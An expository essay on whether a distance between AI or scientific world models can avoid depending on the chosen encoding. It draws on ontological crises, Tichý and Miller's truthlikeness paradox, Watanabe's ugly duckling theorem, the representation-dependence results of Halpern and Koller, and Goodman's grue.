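# Can a distance between world models avoid favouring one encoding?

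## World models, distances between them, and why values might need one

A world model is a description from which an agent predicts what it will observe, often using states or causes it does not observe. A distance between world models is a number that measures how far apart two such descriptions are. Philosophers of science have looked for such a distance to say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. People who study how an agent's goals should survive a change in its beliefs want one to distinguish minor revisions of those beliefs from major ones. Both groups face the difficulty that one can describe the same models in different terms, and most ways of computing a distance give different numbers when the terms change.

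The philosopher Pavel Tichý used a small example in 1974, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out in detail. The weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which makes eight possible states. The simplest kind of world model asserts one of these states, such as "hot, rainy and windy", and an agent that accepts it expects that weather. A richer model might assign probabilities to the eight states, or add an approaching storm front that the agent cannot see and that explains why rain and wind tend to occur together.

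### When values lose their objects

An agent's values often concern things in its world model, such as atoms, diamonds or people. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's new world model does not contain the things its values concern. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's goals came from a view of life they no longer hold, so they have to work out again what to want.

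De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an artificial case in which an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) also depends on atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may make no reference to atoms, leaving the utility function with nothing to score. One solution is to define utility over the agent's percepts alone, since the set of possible percepts stays the same when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and its percepts are only a proxy for that.

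LessWrong's *Ontology identification* works through a failure of this sort. Programmers who know atomic physics, but not nuclear physics, want an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent's model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then finds evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The models that best fit this evidence contain no type-6 objects, so the utility function returns zero on all of them. The agent now maximises diamond only in the few improbable models where atoms are still basic, such as one in which an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. Most people would instead treat the discovery as news about what carbon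 consists of, and would go on valuing diamonds as before.

The same tutorial mentions a more mundane failure that matters more for distances between world models. An agent may change its internal representation only to save computation. It has learned nothing new about carbon, but the programmers can no longer find carbon in the new representation, and a utility function that refers to the old symbols fails as badly as it would after a discovery in physics.

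### A demand that contains the word "little"

These cases suggest that an agent's values should change little when its world model changes little, and not at all when only the wording changes. De Blanc, who went on to search numerically for the best translation between two models, included a version of this requirement among the conditions for any such translation. The labels on the states should make no difference. If two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different labels, the translation should pair their states exactly, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly do so. De Blanc conceded that the exact case may seem irrelevant, because nobody needs to exchange a model for its double. The near case matters more because two models of one reality should each resemble that reality, and so should resemble each other.

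A practical argument also supports the demand. Designers can only check an agent's values against the models they have, and those models will need correcting. If slight corrections could overturn the values, the check would be of little use. The demand still allows slight corrections to overturn *decisions*. For example, an agent that learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed should turn round, though its values have not changed.

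It is unclear what counts as a "little" change. In an interview for AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong was asked whether arriving in a slightly unfamiliar place and learning something new about how the world works call for the same treatment. He answered that such changes lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end. Where the discovery of the atomic nucleus falls on that continuum depends on how the change is measured. It was a vast change if we count new particles and equations, but it changed nothing that a jeweller would notice.

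Hard cases show the dependence on values more clearly. Once the diamond-making agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, counts as carbon. LessWrong compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Someone who knew every fact about the chimpanzee's brain would still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

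*Distance Functions are Hard*, an essay about a failed line of research, concludes from problems like these that reducing a philosophical problem to "find the right distance" may be no progress, because the right distance probably already depends on values. In one of its examples, a small group wanted to say when two proofs rest on the same ideas. They tried counting proofs as similar if a series of small edits leads from one to the other, with a valid proof at every step. This definition counts completely unrelated proofs as similar, because one can append a short, unrelated proof to a long one and then delete the long one a little at a time.

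A commenter on the essay disagreed with its moral, and argued that agents with almost any goals could agree on one metric for concepts and each lose only a negligible amount by using it. Another replied that "almost any" already presupposes a weighting of goals, which is itself a matter of values. The reply seems right, but a choice that nearly every agent could accept is still less arbitrary than one that suits a single agent. The essay gives reason to doubt that a distance alone can carry values from one world model to another. We can still study what a given distance depends on, and whether "changes little" requires a full distance at all, since mathematicians can define some kinds of continuity without one.

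### Metrics, encodings and recodings

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from *a* to *c* by way of *b* is never shorter than going directly. The number of conditions on which two weather states differ is a metric. For example, "hot, rainy, windy" is at distance 1 from "cold, rainy, windy" and at distance 3 from "cold, dry, still". If we draw the eight states as the corners of a cube, this distance is the number of edges on the shortest path between two states.

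A pseudometric is a metric except that it may give distance zero to two different things. Counting disagreements about heat and rain but ignoring wind gives a pseudometric, because "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, rainy, still" have distance zero. This is fine if nobody wants to count the difference. Two world models might include different hidden causes but yield exactly the same predictions, and someone who cares only about predictions will want the distance between them to be zero.

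An encoding is the vocabulary, coordinates or string format in which someone writes down a world model. For example, "hot, rainy, windy" and the string 111 can describe the same state in two encodings. A recoding is a reversible change from one encoding to another. Writing 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no" is a recoding, because a reader can recover the words from the digits. Deleting the last digit is not a recoding, because a reader can't recover what it said. A distance is invariant under a class of recodings if no recoding in the class changes it.

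Recodings come in at least three kinds, and a distance may survive one kind and fail another.

One kind of recoding renames whole models, treating each as a unit with no visible parts. If the eight weather states are named *w*₁ to *w*₈, each of the 40,320 ways to reshuffle the names is a recoding. The names don't show whether *w*₃ belongs near *w*₁.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of choosing new primitive predicates, which keeps "hot" but replaces "rainy" and "windy" with two invented words. Weather is *minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and still. People who speak only of hot, minnesotan and arizonan weather can still describe all eight states, but counting disagreements in their vocabulary reverses some distance comparisons. Logic alone gives no reason to call their words the derived ones, since in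 their language "rainy" has to be defined, as "hot if and only if minnesotan". With only eight states, every reshuffling of names corresponds to some choice of three yes-or-no predicates, even if some of those predicates are contrived. Anyone who wants to allow new predicates without allowing every renaming must therefore say which predicates are admissible.

Many models have adjustable parameters, which a smooth, reversible formula can convert into different ones. For example, a forecaster can report how much the temperature varies from day to day using the standard deviation or its square, the variance.

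### Rewriting a distance and re-applying a rule

Suppose three models of the temperature have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 degrees. If the distance between two models is the difference between their standard deviations, the middle model is equally far from the other two. A forecaster who switches to variances, which are 1, 4 and 9, can treat the distance in two ways. She can *rewrite* the old distance in the new terms by taking square roots before subtracting, which keeps both gaps at 1. Or she can *re-apply* the rule "subtract the parameters" to the variances, which makes the gaps 3 and 5, so the middle model is now closer to the first than to the third.

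Rewriting always works. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, made the point for the parameters of neural networks. They used Riemannian metrics, which assign lengths to very small steps at each point and thereby to whole paths. In a given set of parameters a matrix $G$ represents the metric. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the new parameters change with the old ones, then the matrix in the new parameters is $J^{-\top} G J^{-1}$, and every length stays the same. For the temperature models, $G = 1$ and $J = 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In terms of the variance $v$ the metric therefore becomes $1/(4v)$, and the length of the path from $v = 1$ to $v = 4$ is

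$$\int_1^4 \frac{dv}{2\sqrt{v}} = 1,$$

the same as before. Nothing in this depends on which metric one starts with. Kristiadi and colleagues trace many apparent paradoxes about parameters to a habit of notation. For ordinary Euclidean distance $G$ is the identity matrix, so people leave it out of their formulas, change the parameters, and then assume the identity matrix a second time without noticing.

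Rewriting works for every distance, so it is no evidence for any of them. Physicists had a similar dispute about general relativity, whose equations keep their form in all coordinate systems. Einstein attached great physical significance to this. Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917, as *General Relativity and Background Independence* (2026) recounts, that one can put any theory of spacetime into such a form, including theories that assume a fixed background structure. Similarly, the forecaster's distance gave equal steps of standard deviation equal length to begin with, and it still does when she writes it in variances, using a square root in the formula.

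An agent that has just revised its world model is usually in the harder position, because it has two descriptions and a rule for comparing them but no earlier distance to carry over. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) showed what can go wrong by training models from scratch several times on the same measurements of gene activity in cells. Each model explains the measurements using unobserved numbers called latent variables. The cells fell into similar clusters each time, but the Euclidean distances between the clusters differed significantly from run to run, so a biologist who read those distances as facts about cells would have drawn different conclusions from each run.

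Zhou (2026), in *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, proved a sharper result for AI systems that plan with a learned world model. Such a system represents each history of observations as a point in an internal space. One can stretch some axes of that space more than others and adjust the rest of the model to compensate, without changing any prediction or the score of any plan the system considers. However, the straight-line distances between the points change by different factors.

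Some rules give matching results when applied separately in different encodings, and statistics has a well-known example. A prior is a probability distribution over parameter values, chosen before seeing the data. The result of the rule "spread the probability evenly" depends on which parameter is used, because an even spread over standard deviations is uneven over variances. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed making the prior density proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, where the Fisher information $I(\theta)$ measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters $\theta$. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, explain that two statisticians who apply this rule in different parameters get matching priors. This is possible because the rule uses the probabilities that parameter values give to possible data,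 as well as the values themselves.

However, more than one prior is invariant. Jeffreys declined to use his general rule for a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, because it gave unacceptable results when there were many means to estimate. He came to regard the choice of a prior as a convention, like the choice of units of measurement.

The question about world models can now take an exact form. Let $x$ and $y$ be descriptions of two world models in the same encoding, and let $D$ be a rule that turns two descriptions into a number. Fix a class of recodings. The rule favours no encoding in that class if

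$$D(x, y) = D(A(x), A(y))$$

for every pair of descriptions and every recoding $A$ in the class. Syrota and colleagues imposed this same condition on distances between latent variables, and added that the distance should be "meaningful". They needed the extra word because a rule that returns 0 for identical descriptions and 1 for all others satisfies the equation and is almost useless. For which classes of recodings, then, can a rule satisfy the equation and still separate near from far, and what must someone supply besides the two descriptions to make that possible?

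## Why a distance that favours no encoding can only say "same" or "different"

Suppose we choose the largest possible class of recodings, which is every reversible renaming of the models. A rule that satisfies the equation for this whole class can only distinguish identical models from different ones.

### Carrying any pair to any other

A permutation of a set reshuffles its members so that every place ends up with exactly one of them. Let $D$ be a rule that no permutation changes. Now take any two different descriptions $a$ and $b$, and any other two different descriptions $c$ and $d$. The two pairs may overlap. Some permutation sends $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$, and we can build it from two swaps. First swap $a$ with $c$. This leaves $b$ where it was, unless $b$ was the same description as $c$, in which case it moves to $a$. Call its new position $b'$. Since $a$ and $b$ are different, $b'$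 is not $c$, so we can now swap $b'$ with $d$ without disturbing $c$. By invariance,

$$D(a, b) = D(c, d).$$

The choice of pairs was arbitrary, so $D$ gives the same value $k$ to every pair of distinct descriptions. If $D$ is a metric, $k$ is greater than zero and all distinct models are equally far apart. If $D$ is only a pseudometric, $k$ can also be zero, in which case $D$ does not separate different models.

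The argument uses neither the symmetry of a metric nor the triangle inequality, so a looser definition of distance does not help. Replacing numbers with comparisons such as "$a$ is closer to $b$ than to $c$" does not help either. A permutation that swaps $b$ and $c$ and leaves $a$ alone reverses this comparison, so if the comparison were true and invariant, its opposite would also be true.

Even if only permutations that a computer program can carry out count as changes of notation, they are enough to force all distances between different models to be equal. This restriction rules out most permutations when agents write their world models as finite strings of 0s and 1s, because there are infinitely many such strings. But the proof needs only two swaps, and a simple program can carry out each one. It checks whether its input is one of two listed strings, returns the other one if so, and otherwise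 returns the input unchanged. The physicist Markus Müller used a renaming argument of this kind against the hope of finding a reference machine that is not arbitrary.

An agent that measured its revisions with such a distance would assign the same size to a correction in the last decimal place of a constant and to the move from classical to quantum physics. None of its revisions would count as small, so a demand about small revisions would give it no guidance.

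### 840 distances on eight weather states

The eight weather states show how much a useful distance depends on the choice of encoding. Only 48 permutations of the states, the symmetries of the cube, leave the distance that counts differing conditions unchanged. They come from combining the 6 ways to order heat, rain and wind with the 8 ways to choose which conditions have their two values exchanged. Each of the other 40,272 permutations changes the distance.

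Two permutations produce the same distance exactly when they differ by one of the 48 symmetries. The 40,320 permutations therefore produce 40,320 / 48 = 840 different distances, including the original. In each, every state has three others at distance 1, three at distance 2 and one at distance 3, but which states those are varies from one distance to another. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, rainy, still" are at distance 1 in 360 of the 840, at distance 2 in another 360, and at distance 3 in the remaining 120.

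Averaging the distance over all 840 encodings favours none of them. Every pair of distinct states has the same figures across the encodings, so the average is 12/7 for every pair. The averaged distance therefore shows only whether two states are the same or different, as follows from the permutation argument.

### Counting what two things share

Counting the properties that two things share, instead of comparing their labels, gives the same number for every pair if all properties are allowed. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

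The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it. "Rainy", for example, picks out four of the eight weather states. Eight states have $2^8 = 256$ subsets. A subset that contains two particular states can include or omit each of the other six, so there are $2^6 = 64$ such subsets. Another 64 contain the first state without the second, 64 contain the second without the first, and 64 contain neither. These numbers are the same whichever two states we choose. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. The result is 64/192, or one third, for every pair of states.

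The permutation argument explains why this had to happen. Permuting the eight objects reshuffles the 256 subsets but leaves the full collection unchanged. A count over the full collection therefore favours no labelling, so it must give every pair the same number.

Blumson points out that infinity can't be the cause of the difficulty, because the theorem already holds for a finite number of properties. Many philosophers have nonetheless stated the difficulty by saying that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many. Blumson also tests whether a shorter list of properties would help. Suppose we admit a property only if something has it, and two of the eight kinds of object do not exist. Four properties then drop out, but any two existing objects still share 64. If we instead admit only the most specific properties, of which each object has exactly one, no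 two objects share a property and every resemblance is zero. Both short lists treat the existing objects alike, so they fail in the same way as the full list. Blumson prefers to keep the idea of shared properties and give more weight to properties that are more natural or important.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already criticised weights of this kind in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He notes that in a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. He then considers the suggestion that only important properties should count, and answers that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot is more concerned with their weight and the passengers with where they are going and who owns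 them, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, similarly objected that defining similarity by shared properties only replaces the problem with that of deciding what to count as a property. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue".

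Goodman went further and argued that similarity is worse off than motion. "The train is moving" becomes a complete statement once we say what the train is moving relative to. But once we say that two things are similar in being red, the word "similar" is redundant, because we could just say that both are red. This is a fair point about similarity in a single respect, but it applies less to distances. If someone names heat, rain and wind as the conditions to compare, they have fixed something like a frame of reference, and the number of conditions on which two states differ is still a further fact. Goodman himself accepted a case like this. He allowed that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of how people perceive hues or pitches, nearness on the map can serve as a standard measure of how similar two hues or pitches are. He added that laboratory work creates this measure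 rather than revealing an existing one.

### What survives when an agent reasons with probabilities

Some methods of probabilistic inference have the same trouble. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, studied procedures that start with a set of statements about probabilities, called a knowledge base, and draw conclusions that the statements do not strictly imply. The best-known procedure is maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the statements.

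Suppose we know nothing about an object and our language contains only the word "colourful". Maximum entropy then gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the language instead contains "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means "red, blue or green", each of the three words can apply or not, which gives eight combinations. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability becomes 7/8. Now suppose we know that half of all birds fly. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that a thing is a bird if the basic words are "bird" and "fly", but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird".

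Halpern and Koller define a change of representation as a map from the events of one language to the events of another that respects "or" and "not". The map is *faithful* if one event implies another after translation exactly when it did so before. Translating both "rainy" and "windy" as "stormy" is unfaithful, because it adds the information that rain and wind always occur together. Every permutation of states gives a faithful map. So does a refinement, which adds distinctions the old language lacked, such as translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green". A procedure is *representation independent* if, for every faithful map, it draws a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base.

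Under this condition, the procedure can infer very little from a knowledge base that contains only certainties. Halpern and Koller proved that it can give an event probability 1 if the event follows logically from the knowledge base and probability 0 if its negation does. In all other cases, it can conclude at most that the probability lies between 0 and 1. They call this "essentially entailment" because it adds little to logical deduction.

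The colour example shows roughly why. Suppose that, with no information, the procedure gives "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, and so is translating it as "blue" or as "green", so each of these must also have probability $\alpha$. But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful too, so "red, blue or green" must have probability $\alpha$ as well. If an object can have only one colour, the three separate probabilities add up to that of "red, blue or green", so $3\alpha = \alpha$, which is impossible because $\alpha$ is greater than 0.

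Renaming the states would not have caused this contradiction, because maximum entropy gives an even spread of probability, which stays even when states exchange names. The even spread is the counterpart of the distance that puts all models equally far apart. Both are what remains when all states must be treated alike. Refinements also rule out the even spread, because splitting one state into three changes which spread is even.

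The theorem does not extend to knowledge bases that contain probabilities other than 0 and 1. For these, some representation-independent procedures do go beyond deduction, although the known examples are odd. One infers that an event has probability at least 1/3 whenever it is told only that the probability is at least 1/4. An early version of Halpern and Koller's paper claimed that no such procedure could exist, but the computer scientist Manfred Jaeger showed that one could. Halpern and Koller could still prove that no representation-independent procedure treats two matters as independent by default. A forecaster using such a procedure could not conclude that tomorrow's rain and a coin toss are independent just because she knew of no link between them.

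*Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 1998) shows how to make many existing procedures representation independent, and what they lose as a result. The construction finds the coarsest set of distinctions that the knowledge base requires, applies the original procedure to those distinctions, and leaves all finer questions open. Suppose we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Maximum entropy gives life a probability of 0.5, but 0.75 if we write "plant life or animal life" instead of "life". Jaeger's version gives 0.5 in both cases.

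Jaeger's version of maximum entropy often returns a range where the original returned a number. It also usually loses continuity, which matters more for an agent that wants small revisions to have small effects. Suppose there are two states, and the first is known to have probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$. For every positive $\varepsilon$, however tiny, Jaeger's version gives the first state a probability of exactly 1/2. When $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, the bound rules nothing out, so the knowledge base no longer requires a distinction between the two states, and the procedure allows any probability from 0 to 1.

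### Choosing which recodings to respect

One response to these results is that an agent's vocabulary is itself evidence. Jaeger reports that Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská defended maximum entropy this way, arguing that whether someone speaks of one proposition or of two alternatives is relevant information, so it may reasonably affect the conclusion. Halpern and Koller agree that a choice of language often reflects what its designer believes about the world, but they give a case where vocabularies differ for another reason. Two agents have different vocabularies because they have different sensors. Neither has observed anything yet, but both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. If vocabulary were evidence, they could reasonably hold different beliefs about that distance, and would have to exchange beliefs if they exchanged sensors.

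Halpern and Koller compromise by demanding invariance under only some changes of representation. They accept it when "colourful" is refined into "red, blue or green", but see no reason why a procedure should give the same answers when "red" is translated as "sparrow". To build a procedure that is invariant under a chosen class of changes, they start with a set of prior probability distributions for each language. When new information arrives, they replace each prior with the closest distribution that fits the information, where "closest" means having the smallest relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. They proved that the procedure is invariant under a faithful map exactly when the starting sets in the two languages correspond under that map. The invariance must therefore already be present in the priors, and updating preserves it.

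One of their examples keeps the default assumption of independence by starting with every distribution in which the components of a state are independent. The procedure is then invariant under maps that translate each component by itself or reorder the components, but not under all maps that mix components. If the components of a weather state are heat, rain and wind, the permitted reversible maps can swap the two values of a condition or reorder the conditions. These are the same 48 permutations that preserve the number of conditions on which two states differ. "Minnesotan" mixes heat with rain, so a recoding that introduces it is not one of them.

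As the two ways of arriving at 48 illustrate, when we choose a structure to keep, such as a list of conditions, we also choose a class of recodings, namely those that preserve it. Jeffreys's rule for priors, for example, keeps the probabilities of the data, so its results have to agree only across changes of parameter, a far smaller class than all renamings of the distributions.

The class of permitted recodings also determines how freely the distance can be chosen. Two pairs of states belong to the same family if some permitted recoding carries one pair to the other, and an invariant distance must be the same for every pair in a family. Under all 40,320 permutations, the 28 pairs of weather states form a single family. Under the 48 symmetries they form three, with 12 pairs that differ on one condition, 12 that differ on two, and 4 that differ on all three. But invariance doesn't determine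 which distance each family gets. Giving the three families distances 2, 2 and 1 would also produce an invariant metric, although it would make opposite kinds of weather the most alike. For probability distributions, Chentsov's theorem describes a class of recodings that leaves only one possibility, apart from the choice of unit.

Nobody needs a distance to be invariant under every permutation, since no scientist changes notation by swapping two arbitrary theories and leaving all the others alone. This is why useful distances can exist despite the original result. But dropping that requirement does not by itself supply a distance, and invariance under a much smaller class of permutations can still leave one that only distinguishes "same" from "different".

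Suppose we admit new weather predicates only if we can build them from "hot", "rainy" and "windy" using "not" and "if and only if". That permits 1,344 of the 40,320 permutations, about 3 per cent. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, dry, still" differ on all three of the original conditions. But both are minnesotan and both are arizonan, so in the vocabulary of hot, minnesotan and arizonan they differ on only one. Recodings in this class can carry any pair of distinct states to any other such pair, so an invariant distance still has to make all distinct states equally far apart.

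We also can't avoid the choice by treating no recoding as harmless, because the distance could then be large when an agent rewrote its world model only to save computation. Anyone who counts the 48 recodings as harmless but not the other 1,296 needs a reason for treating "rainy" as a single condition and "minnesotan" as a mixture of two.

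## Grue, the weather example and the appeal to natural properties

The dispute over whether "rainy" is more basic than "minnesotan" grew out of a question about scientific progress. Karl Popper thought that past and present scientific theories are very likely false, but that later ones can improve on earlier ones. He therefore needed to define how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his definition, a theory gets closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false consequences without losing true ones.

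In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can improve on another in this way. If a theory has a false consequence *f*, adding a truth *t* that it did not already imply also gives it the new false consequence "*f* and *t*". If the theory is instead weakened so that it loses a false consequence *g* but keeps *f*, it also loses the true consequence "if *f*, then *g*". The original theory implied this conditional because it implied *g*, and the conditional is true because *f* is false. The weakened theory can't imply the conditional, because the conditional and *f* together imply *g*.

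Tichý suggested counting mistakes about a few basic conditions instead of counting consequences. The eight weather states have illustrated this distance so far. Miller replied by changing the basic conditions.

### Counting mistakes in two vocabularies

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Miller replaced "rainy" with "minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy) and "windy" with "arizonan" (hot if and only if windy). The table describes each of the eight states in both vocabularies and counts the mistakes someone would make by asserting that state.

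| Heat, rain and wind | Mistakes | Heat, minnesotan and arizonan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
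| cold, rainy, still | 2 | cold, not minnesotan, arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Three of the cold states are enough for Miller's argument. The forecasts "cold, rainy, windy", "cold, dry, windy" and "cold, dry, still" contain one, two and three mistakes in the first vocabulary, but three, two and one in the second, so their ranking is reversed.

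If two states agree about heat, the distance between them stays the same. If they disagree about heat, a distance of $d$ becomes $4 - d$, because they agree about "minnesotan" exactly when they disagree about rain, and agree about "arizonan" exactly when they disagree about wind. Of the 28 pairs, 20 therefore keep their distance, four go from 1 to 3, and four go from 3 to 1.

Logic can't favour either set of words, because each is defined from the other in the same way, and a logical test that rejects one set as compound also rejects the other. Physicists can also formulate a real theory, such as Newton's, with various sets of primitive concepts, and they usually regard the results as one theory. If the theory's closeness to the truth depended on the formulation, saying that it was closer to the truth than its predecessors would do little to show that science makes progress.

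### The same reversal with measured quantities

One might suspect that the trouble comes from yes-or-no conditions, and that real measurements would be less easy to manipulate. Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, extended the argument to numerical quantities, and Popper later published a simpler example. It concerns two quantities $x$ and $y$, which could be the velocities of two objects. Someone else prefers to work with

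$$p = y - 2x, \qquad q = 2y - 3x.$$

Solving for the original quantities gives $x = q - 2p$ and $y = 2q - 3p$, so the formulas are again the same in both directions. The table gives the predictions of two false theories, as Eyre presents them in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (2023).

| | $x$ | $y$ | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Second theory | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
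| True values | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The first theory is more accurate about both $x$ and $y$, and the second is more accurate about both $p$ and $q$. Giving one quantity in a pair more weight than the other makes no difference, because the same theory is more accurate about both. Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper wrote that he was tempted to say physics was tottering. He was sure that it wasn't, but knew of no general method for avoiding the result.

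Degrees of belief are open to a similar reversal. The philosopher James Joyce argued that they should obey the rules of probability because, for any set that breaks the rules, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 1/2 and its denial 1/4, which add up to less than 1. Inaccuracy is measured here by the sum of the squared gaps between these numbers and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 are then less inaccurate in both cases, at about 0.28 rather than 0.31 if the claim is true, and 0.78 rather than 0.81 if it is false.

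In *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Fitelson (2011) constructed two new quantities from which one can recover the original truth values. When one translates the agent's beliefs into estimates of these quantities, the beliefs that break the rules of probability are more accurate in both cases. One could reply that an agent's estimates need not translate along with the quantities. Averages often don't, since the average of some squares generally differs from the square of the average. But Joyce had refused to treat degrees of belief as averages of this kind, so Fitelson asked him for another account of what an estimate is.

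Eyre's own answer to Popper's example starts from measurement error. No measurement is exact, and errors in $x$ and $y$ produce errors in $p$ and $q$. Suppose the errors in $x$ and $y$ are independent and each has variance $a^2$. It follows that the errors in $p$ and $q$ have variances of $5a^2$ and $13a^2$ and a covariance of $8a^2$, so they are almost perfectly correlated. Eyre measures the misfit between a prediction and the observed values by

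$$J = \Delta^{\top} C^{-1} \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists the differences between predicted and observed values, and the matrix $C$ contains the variances and covariances of the observation errors. If the predictions themselves are exact, $J$ is $0.01/a^2$ for the first theory and about $0.073/a^2$ for the second. These figures are the same in both vocabularies, and the first theory wins in both.

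Here the error distribution supplies the distance, which is then rewritten in new terms. Any distance keeps its values when rewritten this way, but this one has the advantage that anyone can check an instrument's errors by measuring the same thing repeatedly. The first theory has the smaller misfit because the errors in $x$ and $y$ were independent and equal. If an instrument had measured $p$ and $q$ with independent and equal errors, the first theory's misfit would have been about 23 times the second's. New equipment could therefore reverse the ranking even though neither the theories nor the truth had changed.

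Eyre accepts that such judgements change. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre 2024) also applies the reply to Miller's argument about the weather. In one illustration, two predictions fit the observations equally badly until the errors become correlated, and then one of them fits well. Popper called this kind of fit corroboration and distinguished it from closeness to the truth, which should not depend on the date or the equipment. Fit may be all an agent needs to decide which of two models to trust, but to measure how far its world model has changed, it needs a distance that doesn't also depend on which sensors it has.

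### What grue changes

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is another example of a recoding with symmetrical definitions, but it affects different distances. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But they conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*, which must be blue if it is grue.

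Rudolf Carnap tried to exclude words such as "grue" because their definitions mention a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why this fails. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" also mentions a time, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*.

Suppose an agent will make ten observations of stones, and the meaning of "grue" changes after the fifth. We can compare the distances between three models. The first predicts green throughout, the second predicts green and then blue from the sixth observation, and the third predicts green and then blue from the fourth. A switch is a point where the predicted colour word changes from one observation to the next.

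| Model | In green and blue | Switches | In grue and bleen | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 10 green | 0 | 5 grue, 5 bleen | 1 |
| Blue from the sixth | 5 green, 5 blue | 1 | 10 grue | 0 |
| Blue from the fourth | 3 green, 7 blue | 1 | 3 grue, 2 bleen, 5 grue | 2 |

The number of observations on which two models disagree is the same in both vocabularies. "Always green" and "blue from the sixth" disagree on five observations, "blue from the fourth" and "blue from the sixth" disagree on two, and "always green" and "blue from the fourth" disagree on seven. Someone who cares about how regular the world is according to each model might instead measure distance by the difference in the number of switches. In the vocabulary of green and blue, the nearest neighbour of "blue from the sixth" is then "blue from the fourth", at distance 0. In the vocabulary of grue and bleen, the distance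 between those two models is 2, and the nearest neighbour of "blue from the sixth" is "always green", at distance 1.

To count disagreements, we only need to compare two models' predictions for the same observation. If we exchange the words for both models, they still agree or disagree as before, which is also why exchanging the two values of one weather condition was among the 48 harmless permutations. To count switches, we have to decide whether a single model predicts the same colour for the fifth and sixth observations, and speakers of the two vocabularies answer that differently.

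A distance that is invariant under all such exchanges, whichever observations they affect, can depend only on *which observations the models disagree about*. For any two models, we can exchange the words at exactly those observations where the first predicts blue. The first model then predicts green throughout, and the second predicts blue exactly where the two originally disagreed. Some distances that refer to switches meet this condition. One counts the points at which exactly one of the two models switches, and it gives the same results for the three models in both vocabularies. But no invariant distance can depend on whether a model is orderly or patternless. It must put "always green" and "blue from the sixth" exactly as far apart as two patternless models that disagree only about the last five stones.

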